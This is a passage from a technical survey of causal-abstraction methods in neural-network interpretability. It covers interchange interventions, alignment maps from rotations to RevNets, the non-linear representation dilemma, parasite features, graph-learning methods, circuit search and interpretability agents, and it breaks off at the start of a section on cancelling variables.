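Making separate replacements along each route can expose errors that ordinary interchange interventions miss. This is especially useful for testing a claim that nothing outside the graph matters, because it randomises everything outside the graph at once. Interchange interventions are better for testing what a variable does. Both methods measure only outputs, so neither tests whether the intermediate variables take the right values.

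Erik Jenner considers many of these differences historical accidents. Researchers can combine parts of the different methods, for example by unfolding the graph while still comparing outputs case by case.

### Rewriting the network's graph

Researchers who use causal scrubbing often rewrite the network's computational graph before they test it. They may replace it with any other graph that gives the same output on every input. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* lists several common rewrites:

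- copying a node, so that each copy can have a different role
- combining several nodes that compute one feature
- splitting an activation into the part along some direction and the rest
- splitting an activation into a predicted value and an error

The last of these helps with quantities that vary continuously. In the bracket experiment, one head was supposed to measure the proportion of opening brackets, p. The researchers wrote its output h as

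h = φ(p) + (h − φ(p))

where φ(p) is the output they would expect for that proportion. They then claimed that only φ(p) matters and replaced the error term with one from a random input. If φ is a poor guess, the error term contains useful information and the score drops.

These rewrites also affect the test. Suppose two unimportant nodes feed into the same important node. A researcher can take both nodes' activations from one random input or from two different ones. If every unimportant node had its own random input, splitting a node in two would change the test, even though the network still computed the same thing. By default, Redwood Research uses one random input for all the unimportant parents of a node.

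Unlimited rewriting would make the test meaningless. If a rewrite only had to preserve the outputs, a researcher could make the earlier adding network start with its last two inputs instead of its first two, and then "confirm" whichever graph they liked. According to the appendix, they could even replace the network with a table of its answers. It describes causal scrubbing as a way to check a given interpretation, not to guarantee that the interpretation is mechanistic.

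In the comments on Erik Jenner's post, one reader argues that the usual graph of a network isn't special either, since there's no reason to think attention heads are the right pieces. Jenner replies that if any rewrite is allowed, a hypothesis no longer makes a precise claim about the original computation, though he adds that it may not have one canonical graph.

A researcher can rewrite a causal graph more safely by splitting an activation into two parts than by replacing activations with a table of answers. The two parts add up to the original activation, so a claim about one part is still a claim about something the network computes, whereas the table contains none of the original activations. A researcher who rewrites the graph should therefore publish the new version and show how to recover the network's activations from its nodes.

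## How flexible the map between network and graph may be

A high IIA is evidence for a graph only if the alignment map could have produced a low one. In the equality task, the graph with both comparisons passed when its variables were mapped to the network through a learned rotation, but not when they were mapped to whole neurons. A more flexible map can raise IIA further, even in networks that have learned nothing.

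### From whole neurons to any invertible function

All the interchange interventions in this section use the DAS formula, with an invertible function φ in place of the rotation:

h′ = φ⁻¹ [first k entries of φ(h_source), remaining entries of φ(h_base)]

In the alignment map, the function φ rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of the same length. It must be invertible so that the researcher can undo the rewriting after the swap.

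Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, compare three classes of φ, each of which reflects a different assumption about how networks store information:

- **Whole neurons.** φ leaves the activations unchanged, and the researcher only chooses which neurons to swap. This assumes that each variable has its own neurons.
- **Linear subspaces.** φ is a rotation, as in DAS. Some researchers also allow linear maps that stretch the space. Both assume that the network stores variables along directions.
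- **Arbitrary invertible functions.** φ can bend or rearrange the activation space in any way that it can undo.

Each class of maps contains the one before it, so allowing looser maps can't lower the best possible IIA for a graph.

A good reason to want the loosest class is that a network may store a variable non-linearly. Suppose a network represents "no" by points near the centre of a plane and "yes" by points on a ring around it. No single direction separates the two, but the distance from the centre does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are clearly non-linear. It adds that nobody at the time knew of a pretrained language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly. Whether some apparent examples count depends on the definition of non-linear. Language models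 arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as non-linear, but a rotation can still isolate the plane that contains the circle.

For their non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues used a reversible network called a RevNet. Each of its layers splits the list into halves p and q and computes

p′ = p + F(q),  q′ = q + G(p′)

where F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting G(p′) from q′ recovers q, and subtracting F(q) from p′ then recovers p. A RevNet with more or wider layers can represent more complicated maps.

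### Why an unrestricted map fits any graph

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, any graph that solves a task can pass every interchange intervention on any network that solves it. The proof needs five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one after another, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
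- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that makes the network give that answer, without a tie.
- The network is large enough to give every variable its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy the second one, if activations are real numbers of unlimited precision. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a trained equality network and found no two with the same activations.

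The equality task shows how the proof works. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the graph's only variable stores the first object. The base input is (1, 1, 2, 3) and the source input is (7, 7, 8, 9).

1. On ordinary runs, φ replaces the activations with two numbers, each of which identifies the whole input, like a serial number. The base might become (17, 17) and the source (52, 52).
2. The intervention takes the first number from the source, which gives (52, 17). No ordinary run produces this mismatched pair, so the researcher is still free to decide what φ⁻¹ does with it.
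3. The two serial numbers identify both inputs, so the researcher can work out the graph's prediction. Replacing the base's first object with 7 gives (7, 1, 2, 3). Neither pair matches, so the prediction is True.
4. The researcher chooses an unused activation vector that makes the network output True, and defines φ⁻¹(52, 17) as that vector.

A small enough change to an activation vector leaves the answer the same, so each answer has a region of uncountably many vectors. The mismatched pairs are countable, so there is always an unused vector. The full proof repeats this argument layer by layer and uses the spare neurons to carry information about earlier variables.

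A researcher who prefers the graph with the left comparison can use the same serial numbers. The source's left pair matches and the base's right pair doesn't, so this graph predicts False for the same intervention. The researcher then defines φ⁻¹(52, 17) as a vector that makes the network output False. The two graphs predict different outputs for this intervention, but each gets a perfect score with its own map.

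In both cases, the map has done the calculation and the network has only converted a chosen vector into an answer. The score also doesn't show where the network stores the variable, because every entry of φ(h) contains the entire input. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under intervention doesn't by itself show where the low-level model represents each high-level variable.

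Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps can miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but unrestricted maps can find any variable, and there is no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between.

### Random networks can pass too

The theorem only shows that a suitable map exists. Gradient descent might never find it, and a map that amounts to a table of answers might fail on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested trained maps on held-out examples.

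They first repeated the equality experiment on a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. With rotations, the scores of the two comparison graphs fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original study. With a ten-layer RevNet, both graphs scored close to 1 in every layer. So the earlier evidence that the third layer no longer held the comparisons depended on using rotations.

The IIA for the graph that stores the first object stayed at about 0.5 with every class of map, even though the proof suggests that a perfect map exists. The RevNet was probably too small. Its IIA on its training examples was over 0.99 when it had only 1,000 of them, but never exceeded 0.55 when it had 1.28 million. The map may also have been harder to learn because the network placed inputs with the same comparisons very close together. In the third layer, the closest such pairs were about 0.0003 apart, compared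 with 0.015 for pairs with different comparisons. Some graphs can therefore still fail the test with a non-linear map of limited size.

However, the most complex map also gave an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights, using the graph with both comparisons. As training went on, simpler maps reached high scores too.

The results were more extreme for language models. The task was to pick the indirect object in sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The graph has a single variable for the order of the names. If the giver is named first, the model should output the second name, and otherwise the first.

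Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, intervening on half the dimensions of the middle layer. Randomly initialised models of every size reached an IIA of 100%. These models can't do the task, but their activations still differ from sentence to sentence, so a flexible map can recover the order of the names and learn which activations produce each answer.

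The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet was nearly perfect both before and after that point, so its score couldn't be used to tell whether the model had learned the task. RevNets with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. Training may therefore lead the model to store the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say that they can't justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

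Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other sets of random starting weights for the 410-million-parameter model, and the search failed to find an alignment for one of them. They suspect that they hadn't tuned the training of the map well enough.

The clearest test used networks whose algorithm was known. The task takes six objects and computes

(a==b and c==d) or (c==d and e==f)

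The And-Or-And graph has a variable for each bracket. The And-Or graph has one variable for c==d and another for whether a==b or e==f. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use And-Or-And in their second layer and others to use And-Or there. The table gives approximate IIA in that layer.

| Network trained to use | Graph tested | Rotation | RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | 1.00 | Close to 1.00 |
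| And-Or-And | And-Or | 0.75 | Close to 1.00 |
| And-Or | And-Or | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Rotations identified the right graph both times, but the difference between the graphs almost disappeared with the RevNet. This is good evidence for using rotations when the network stores its variables linearly, but these networks were trained to store each variable in particular neurons, which is the easiest case for a rotation.

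### The dispute over linear subspaces

Researchers were already arguing about linear maps before the theorem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that copying a value along a direction can change the output in the expected way even if the network doesn't use that direction to represent the variable. The intervention can activate a dormant pathway, which could affect the output but doesn't on normal inputs.

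For example, suppose the input x is +1 or −1, and a network computes

h₁ = x,  h₂ = 0,  h₃ = x,  output = 2h₂ + h₃

The network always outputs x, which it gets from h₃. It ignores h₁, and h₂ is dormant. Suppose a researcher tests the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, (0.71, 0.71, 0). Copying the value along it from a run with x = +1 into a run with x = −1 changes the activations from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). The output becomes 2 − 1 = 1, as if x had changed. The reverse swap works too, so the direction has a perfect IIA even though it doesn't include h₃. The swaps work because the direction picks up x from h₁ and changes the output through h₂.

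Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They conclude that researchers need more evidence before saying that a subspace represents a variable, not that they should stop intervening on subspaces.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. Another small network shows how that can happen:

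h₁ = a,  h₂ = b − a,  output = h₁ + h₂

If a is 3 and b is 5, the activations are (3, 2) and the output is 5. Copying h₁ from a run where a is 7 changes the activations to (7, 2) and the output to 9. A graph with one variable for a and another for b − a predicts this result, and it seems reasonable to say that h₁ stores a.

But the direction of h₁, (1, 0), is the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The first part depends only on h₁ + h₂, which equals b, so it affects the output but doesn't change with a. The second part depends on h₁ − h₂, which changes with a but doesn't affect the output. These are the same two parts as in the first network, so h₁ would count as an illusion.

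Wu and colleagues also argue that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version of the original paper published in 2024.

An intervention can succeed through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, but splitting a direction into a disconnected part and a dormant part doesn't prove that this has happened. The two examples differ in whether any input can produce the state that the intervention creates. No input to the first network produces (0, 1, −1), whereas the second network produces (7, 2) whenever a is 7 and b is 9.

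### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that can occur even when the patched activations look normal. A linear map can join a direction that separates the inputs by one property to an unrelated direction that controls some output. The network then appears to use the property to choose the output.

Their thought experiment is a language model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly. They add a neuron that records the gender of the subject but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose this neuron, h₁, is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and that another direction, h₂, is −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones. Consider the map

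y₁ = h₁,  y₂ = h₂ − h₁

"The man" has activations (−1, −1), which the map turns into y = (−1, 0). Copying y₁ from "The woman" gives y = (1, 0). Undoing the map gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 + 1 = 1, so the model now predicts "are". The intervention makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb, but the map created that connection. A check for unusual activations wouldn't detect the problem, because "The women" also produces (1, 1).

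A rotation is less misleading here because it can't stretch the difference between the two inputs. It can move the activations only as far as (0, 0), on the boundary between "is" and "are". But rotations can still mislead, as the first network in the subspace dispute shows. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a misleading linear map exists whenever the inputs form tight, well-separated groups along the first direction, relative to the distance that the activations must move along the second. They also prove a version for rotations under stricter conditions.

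They then looked for such features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions. In Pythia 1B, this map made the subject's gender control the verb's number. Rotations alone had a less consistent effect.

The second case is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed the graph. It describes two-digit addition and has a variable for whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right. Earlier work had failed to align the model with this variable using rotations, but the slightly looser map succeeded.

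Sutter, Yao and colleagues then moved the activations to many different points in the two dimensions and recorded how the answer changed. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one. Moving along the perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. When they did the same for ordinary subject-verb agreement, the activations for singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, as they should if the model uses that information.

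Removing the two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at 99.12% on average. This suggests that the model doesn't need the two dimensions, although language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. It is harder to explain away that the same kind of map could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would do. The map's success with 10 is therefore poor evidence that this subspace holds the carry variable. The model might still store the carry elsewhere, or in a non-linear form.

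### Restrictions and checks

**Linearity.** Restricting φ to linear maps blocks the construction in the theorem, which needs a separate rule for every mismatched pair. Among linear maps, rotations are the safer default because they can't amplify a small difference until it changes the output. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a related limit, defining a representation with linear maps that can't make any vector longer. Imposing this limit on both φ and its inverse would leave only rotations and reflections. That would exclude the map in the gender example and any map that could find a ring-shaped variable, but not the misleading direction in the first network of the subspace dispute.

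**Capacity.** A researcher who needs a non-linear map can limit its size and report how the score changes as the map grows. A graph that needs only a one-layer RevNet has better support than one that needs eight layers, but there is no agreed cutoff. Researchers who used probes had the same argument about capacity years earlier and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled it. One method those researchers used was to check how well a probe could learn arbitrary labels. The equivalent for an alignment map is to test graphs that nobody believes, such as one in which a carry changes the answer by 7. If those graphs also score well, the map is too flexible.

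**Random networks.** The researcher can train the same map on an untrained copy of the network and compare the two scores. In the name-order experiment with the eight-layer RevNet, both scores were about 100%, so the high score on the trained model was no evidence of anything it had learned. This comparison takes little work and should be routine, but a higher score on the trained network isn't enough. A parasite feature may depend on a direction that controls verbs, which a model probably acquires only through training. The map would then score poorly on the random network even though its high score on the trained one was misleading.

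**Unseen inputs.** In the main name-order experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training set. Sutter and colleagues repeated it on the 410-million-parameter model with no names shared between the two sets. The RevNet could no longer align the random model, but it still aligned the trained model perfectly, and rotations did reasonably well. This is the most encouraging result for non-linear maps, since the test separates a model that can do the task from one that can't. New inputs don't always separate them, though. In the equality task, the objects are random lists of numbers, so the test objects were already new, and random networks still scored over 80%.

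**Normal activations.** The researcher can also check whether the patched activations resemble those from ordinary runs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues discuss a 2025 paper by Satchel Grant and co-authors that distinguishes harmless departures, which don't affect the output, from harmful ones, which activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. This check would catch the dormant pathway in the first network of the subspace dispute. But limiting the distance from ordinary activations wouldn't by itself stop the construction in the theorem, because the researcher could choose vectors extremely close to ordinary ones that give the desired answer. The gender example passes the check completely, so the researcher also has to check that the patched activations fit the particular pair of inputs. For example, changing "man" to "woman" should not produce the activations for "women".

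## Learning the graph from the network

Researchers can test a hand-drawn graph only if someone has thought of it. Several methods instead derive a graph from recorded data or from the network's responses to interventions. They differ mainly in what the researcher must specify beforehand, usually the list of variables and sometimes the arrows too.

### Concepts from autoencoders

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, made an early attempt with networks that classify photographs. They wanted a Bayesian network whose variables were concepts that people could recognise. Their procedure was as follows:

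1. Train autoencoders at several layers. Each one compresses a layer's activations into a set of small images, and each small image shows where in the photograph some pattern occurs. These are the concepts.
2. Run the network on many photographs, setting each concept to zero with probability 0.1, and record the values of the later concepts and the output.
3. Average each concept over the whole photograph and sort the averages into two bins.
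4. Fit a table of probabilities for each concept, given the concepts one level earlier.

Training the autoencoders put far more weight on preserving the network's classification than on reproducing the activations exactly, and it also rewarded sparse, smooth concepts. Harradon and colleagues changed the concepts instead of the raw activations because arbitrary changes to activations could create combinations that no photograph produces.

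The fitted model gives the effect of setting a concept to a value c:

effect = P(output | do(concept = c), Z) − P(output | Z)

Here Z is the evidence about the photograph, leaving out anything the concept affects. Averaging over the concept's likely values gives its expected effect. In a network that detects pedestrians, a concept that seemed to follow a person's outline had an expected effect of 0.097, while one for feet had 0.0007. But positive and negative effects can cancel in the average. If a concept's two values were equally likely, and one raised the probability of "pedestrian" as much as the other lowered it, the expected effect would be zero however much the concept mattered.

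Harradon and colleagues fixed the shape of this graph when they chose the layers and trained the autoencoders. Every concept has an arrow to every concept at the next level, and no arrow skips a level, so the data determined only the probabilities. They suggest learning the arrows as future work.

The choice of concepts also limits what the graph can explain. Averaging over the photograph discards position, so a head above a pair of feet gives the same values as a head below them. If a later layer responds to only one of these arrangements, the graph cannot represent the difference.

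### Labelled features and hidden causes

*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) presents a method that learns a causal graph's arrows but not its variables. The method is for auditors who can see a network's predictions but not its activations. The variables are the network's prediction and features that people have labelled in each image, such as the shape of a bird's bill.

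A list of labelled features is rarely complete, and a missing feature can make another one look important. Suppose a network responds to wing colour, and birds with red wings usually have curved bills. If nobody has labelled wing colour, bill shape will be associated with the prediction even if changing the bill would not affect it.

Sani and colleagues therefore use FCI, an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. Like the PC algorithm, it deletes links by testing for independence. It then works out directions from the pattern of independences, using the added rule that a prediction can't cause a feature of the image. A link between a feature and the prediction can take three forms:

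- feature → prediction, if the feature is a cause of the prediction
- feature ↔ prediction, if an unrecorded variable causes both and the feature is not a cause
- feature ◦→ prediction, if the feature is a cause, or there is a hidden common cause, or both

They tested this on artificial images of bars, circles and triangles. They built the classifier so that its prediction depended only on horizontal and vertical bars. Triangles were more common in images with a horizontal bar or a circle. They then left horizontal bars off the list of features.

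Triangles were associated with the prediction, but circles were not. If triangles caused the prediction, circles would be associated with it too, because circles make triangles more likely. FCI therefore put a ↔ between triangles and the prediction, which correctly indicated that they share a hidden cause. It put a ◦→ from vertical bars to the prediction, which marks them as a possible cause.

FCI assumes that independences in the data are not coincidences. Exact relations between activations break that assumption, but labelled features are less likely to. Two bird images with the same labels still have different pixels, so the labels don't fully determine the prediction. Sani and colleagues still have to leave out features that determine one another.

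The results on real images are less convincing. Sani and colleagues repeated the search on resampled data and counted how often the search identified each feature as a cause or possible cause. For a network that sorts birds into nine groups, their text lists size, eye colour and bill shape among the most stable features, but one of their captions lists wing shape and wing pattern.

For a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, the most stable features were infiltration, effusion and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). All three are clinically plausible. But the study used only 239 images, and the researchers picked comparison images whose radiology reports listed no findings, so none of those could have any of the seven labelled abnormalities. This choice correlates every abnormality with pneumonia, and so with the prediction, regardless of what the network responds to.

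### Interactions between parts of the input

Another way to build a graph needs no labels. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, explain a network's output on one input by masking parts of it. If the input has n parts, such as words, there are 2ⁿ ways to mask them. Let v(S) be the network's output when only the parts in the set S are visible. The effect of S is

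w(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S

where |S| is the number of parts in S. This is the share of the output that appears only when everything in S is visible. In game theory it is called the Harsanyi dividend.

Suppose a network scores how positive a text is, and the text is "not bad":

| Visible words | Output v | Effect w |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| not | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
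| bad | −2 | −2 − 1 = −3 |
| not, bad | 3 | 3 − 0 − (−2) + 1 = 6 |

The graph has one node for each word, one for each effect and one for the output. The node for the pair works like a logical AND, because it adds its 6 only when both words are visible. The effects then add up to 1 − 1 − 3 + 6 = 3, which is the network's output.

Ren and colleagues prove that the effects add up to the network's output for all 2ⁿ masked inputs, so they call the graph faithful. But the proof works for any function, including a network with random weights, because it fits 2ⁿ outputs with 2ⁿ effects, so the exact match is not evidence about how the network works.

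More interestingly, they found that most effects are close to zero. For most of the networks they studied, 10 to 100 effects were enough to approximate the output. They also trained two networks on functions with known interactions. The overlap between the largest effects and the true interactions was 0.97 for one network and 0.98 for the other, where 1 is perfect.

Even for the same network and input, the graph also depends on what value replaces a masked part. Suppose a network multiplies two numbers, and both are 1. If masking replaces a number with 0, the pair has an effect of 1 and there are no other effects. If masking replaces it with −1, there is an effect of 1 when neither number is visible, −2 for each number alone and 4 for the pair. Ren and colleagues choose the replacement values partly to make the graph sparser, though they keep each value close to its variable's average.

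The full calculation is expensive too. An input of twenty words needs about a million runs, and the resulting graph describes only that input.

Graphs of this kind, like those of Sani and colleagues, show how inputs influence the output but not the steps in between. For example, suppose the network that adds three numbers receives 1, 3 and 5. If masking sets a number to 0, the inputs' effects on the output are 1, 3 and 5, with no interactions, and the intermediate sum S₁ never appears.

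Ren and colleagues add nodes for groups of inputs that occur together in several effects. These nodes shorten the description of the graph, but they needn't match anything inside the network. A graph of input influence is enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a classifier responds to a feature, but it won't help someone who wants to find and change the calculation behind that response.

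### Circuit search

Circuit search looks inside the network, starting with its computational graph and removing the arrows that a behaviour doesn't need. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes the main methods. ACDC prunes the graph by intervening on it, while EAP (edge attribution patching) and EAP-IG use gradients to score the arrows.

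An edge-by-edge search needs original inputs, matching altered inputs and a threshold. It goes like this:

1. Start with every arrow in place and work backwards from the output.
2. Take an arrow from A to B. Give B the value that A has on the altered input, but let everything else that reads A keep the original value.
3. Measure the mismatch between the new output and the full network's output.
4. If the mismatch has grown by less than the threshold, remove the arrow permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
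5. Go on to the next arrow, leaving the earlier removals in place.

Every arrow needs its own run of the network. Gemma 2 2B has about 26,500 arrows between its attention heads and MLP blocks, and a graph of neurons would have far more. EAP instead scores every arrow with the gradient approximation that researchers use for neurons, which takes only two ordinary runs and one backward pass:

score(A → B) = (A on original input − A on altered input) × ∂M/∂(input to B)

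M is again a measure of the output.

The methods can give different results when one component can compensate for the loss of another. Suppose components A and B are both 1 on the original input and 0 on the altered input, and the output is min(1, A + B).

- Edge-by-edge search keeps one of them. If it tests A first, B alone holds the output at 1, so it removes A. Removing B as well would lower the output to 0, so B stays. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead.
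- EAP keeps neither. On the original input the sum is 2, so a small change in A or B has no effect and both gradients are zero.
- EAP-IG keeps both. If A and B rise steadily together, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way between the two inputs and 0 for the second. The average gives each a score of about 0.5.

All of these searches keep the units they start with and only remove arrows, so they can't find a variable that no single unit represents. In the rotated AND network, a search over neurons would keep both neurons and all their arrows, but it would miss the direction that represents the first input because that direction isn't one of the units. A researcher could search over other units, such as the sparse features of an attribution graph, but would have to choose them before the search begins.

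A circuit also lacks the rules of a high-level model. It shows which components feed which others, but someone still has to work out what each component computes.

### Learning the variables and the arrows together

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the variables, their grouping and the arrows together. They assume that neurons affect one another only through a few factors. Each factor depends on some neurons and affects others, and the factors become the variables of the high-level model.

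Let A be a table of the arrows between neurons, where A_ij is 1 if neuron i affects neuron j. The assumption is that

A_ij = 1 exactly when some factor k has Q_ik = 1 and R_jk = 1

where Q_ik is 1 if neuron i feeds factor k, and R_jk is 1 if factor k feeds neuron j. The smallest number of factors that can reproduce A is its Boolean rank, and the method needs this rank to be low.

For example, suppose factor 1 affects neurons d and e, and factor 2 affects e and f. Neuron a feeds factor 1, b feeds factor 2, and c feeds both. The arrows between the neurons are then:

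| | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We can read the factors off this table. Rows a and b are the smallest, and each lists everything that one factor affects. Row c just combines them. This works because a and b each feed only one factor. Saulus and colleagues call such neurons anchors, and require every factor to have at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one that receives input only from that factor, such as d or f here.

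They prove three main results:

- If the neurons do interact only through factors, the model over the factors is a causal abstraction of the network. It correctly predicts the factors' values when a researcher sets neurons by hand.
- If every factor has anchors, the table A determines the factors and their arrows, apart from the order in which someone numbers the factors.
- If each factor is also a linear function of the neurons that feed it, its values are determined up to a change of scale and a constant shift. Without some such restriction, any one-to-one relabelling of the values fits equally well.

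Learning A from data further assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that independences are not coincidences. Exact relations between activations violate the second assumption. The theory also assumes that the number of factors is known.

A learned variable may cover several coordinates, and two training runs may arrange them differently. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* shows that researchers can always safely reorder the coordinates, or rewrite those inside a block in any reversible way, as long as they keep track of each block and always intervene on all of it. Mixing blocks can change the causal variables even when it preserves all the information. For example, suppose one representation stores two bits, x₁ and x₂, and another stores y₂ = x₂ and a bit y₁ that is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ. Setting x₁ to 0 in the first corresponds to copying y₂ into y₁ in the second,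 not to setting y₁ to a fixed value.

Saulus and colleagues first tested their method on simulated systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 known factors. They trained a model by gradient descent to predict each variable through the factors, with constraints that ruled out loops and required anchors. When at least one of the steps into and out of the factors was linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Randomly mixing the true factors together still gave 0.64 to 0.70 in the settings where they reported this comparison, so the margin is smaller than it looks. When neither step was linear, the correlation fell to 0.63.

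The only trained networks in the study were five small ones, each with 96 hidden neurons, that decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. The obvious method is to check divisibility by 2 and by 3. Saulus and colleagues collected 200,000 ordinary runs and 48,000 in which they replaced one neuron's activation with another of its usual values. They then learned two or three factors.

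Their overall scores were 0.72 for the concepts they expected and 0.07 for unrelated ones, but the scores for single concepts are more informative. The table shows each concept's best match with any factor, averaged over the five networks. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and also detects non-linear relations.

| Concept | Best match |
|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 (the answer) | 0.55 |
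| Divisible by 3 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (unrelated) | 0.14 |

The method clearly found divisibility by 2, which depends only on the last digit. The match for 3 is weak. Every multiple of 6 is a multiple of 3, so a variable that held only the final answer would already have a correlation of 0.63 with divisibility by 3. The sum of the digits, which people use to check for divisibility by 3, matched only slightly better than an unrelated concept.

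Saulus and colleagues point out that the networks may solve the task in some unexpected way, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the method failed. The experiment can't tell these two explanations apart because it compares factors with concepts only on ordinary runs. The researchers did not set the factors by hand to check whether the network responds as the learned graph predicts, and they leave that test for future work.

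In a large network, the assumptions could hold only approximately. A neuron that feeds only factor 1 must have no effect at all on a neuron fed only by factor 2. But in fully connected layers, nearly every neuron has some effect on every neuron in the next layer, so two factors that link the same pair of layers can't both have anchors unless the method ignores small effects.

All the influence between neurons must also pass through a few factors. This is plausible for one simple task on a narrow set of inputs, but much less so for a language model reading ordinary text, which probably represents more concepts than it has neurons. Only the anchors have to be specialised, so most neurons could still serve several concepts. Saulus and colleagues think it reasonable that a large network has some anchor neurons, but they haven't measured whether it does. Networks trained to have very few non-zero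 weights may be a better place to try the method.

### Language-model agents

Language-model agents can propose explanations and run experiments to test them, but the 2026 systems described here automate only parts of building a graph. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses agents to look for candidate variables. One agent writes sets of prompts and searches for features that distinguish them. Another proposes competing descriptions of a feature and tests them on new prompts. These descriptions were better than ones written in a single attempt, but the system doesn't look for arrows between the features.

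Other agents start from a circuit that someone has already found. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits. For each component, the agent repeatedly read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. The same model then grouped components with similar descriptions, which automates part of the work of forming variables.

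The descriptions and groups often agreed with those of the human researchers. But the model did about as well when Haklay and colleagues gave it a fixed batch of results and asked for an answer in one go. Agreement with published work is also weak evidence, because the model seemed to have memorised at least one of the circuits and could guess others from superficial clues. The published descriptions aren't always right, either. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but in a sample of 150 texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

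Khan and colleagues reduced the risk of memorisation by using 84 small transformers trained to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting. Their agent, HYVE, receives the circuit and example inputs and outputs. It observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by intervention. If the test refutes the proposal, HYVE tries another. Finally, it gives each component one of five role labels and describes the whole task.

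| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role label | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common label would have been right for 44% of the components, so the agents learned something about the roles. They scored lower on written descriptions, which suggests that they often got the general role right but the details wrong.

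With the stronger models, the first hypotheses usually fitted the observations. Failures more often came from incomplete test plans, code that crashed or hypotheses the agent never resolved. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but almost half of its code failed to run. On a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, HYVE with Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of 10 components correctly, although the model may again have memorised the published explanation.

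HYVE also writes a short account of how information flows between the components, which is the closest it comes to proposing a causal graph. Khan and colleagues don't score these accounts. Their circuits have fewer than two components on average, so most of them would be a poor test of whether an agent can draw the graph's arrows correctly.

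## How a wrong or coarse graph passes its tests

A graph can pass its tests while missing part of the calculation, even when the alignment map is simple. Suppose a network takes three inputs, x₁, x₂ and t, and computes

h₁ = x₁ + t,  h₂ = x₂ − t,  y = h₁ + h₂

The network adds t to one hidden value and subtracts it from the other. These changes cancel, so the output is always x₁ + x₂.

### A variable that cancels out

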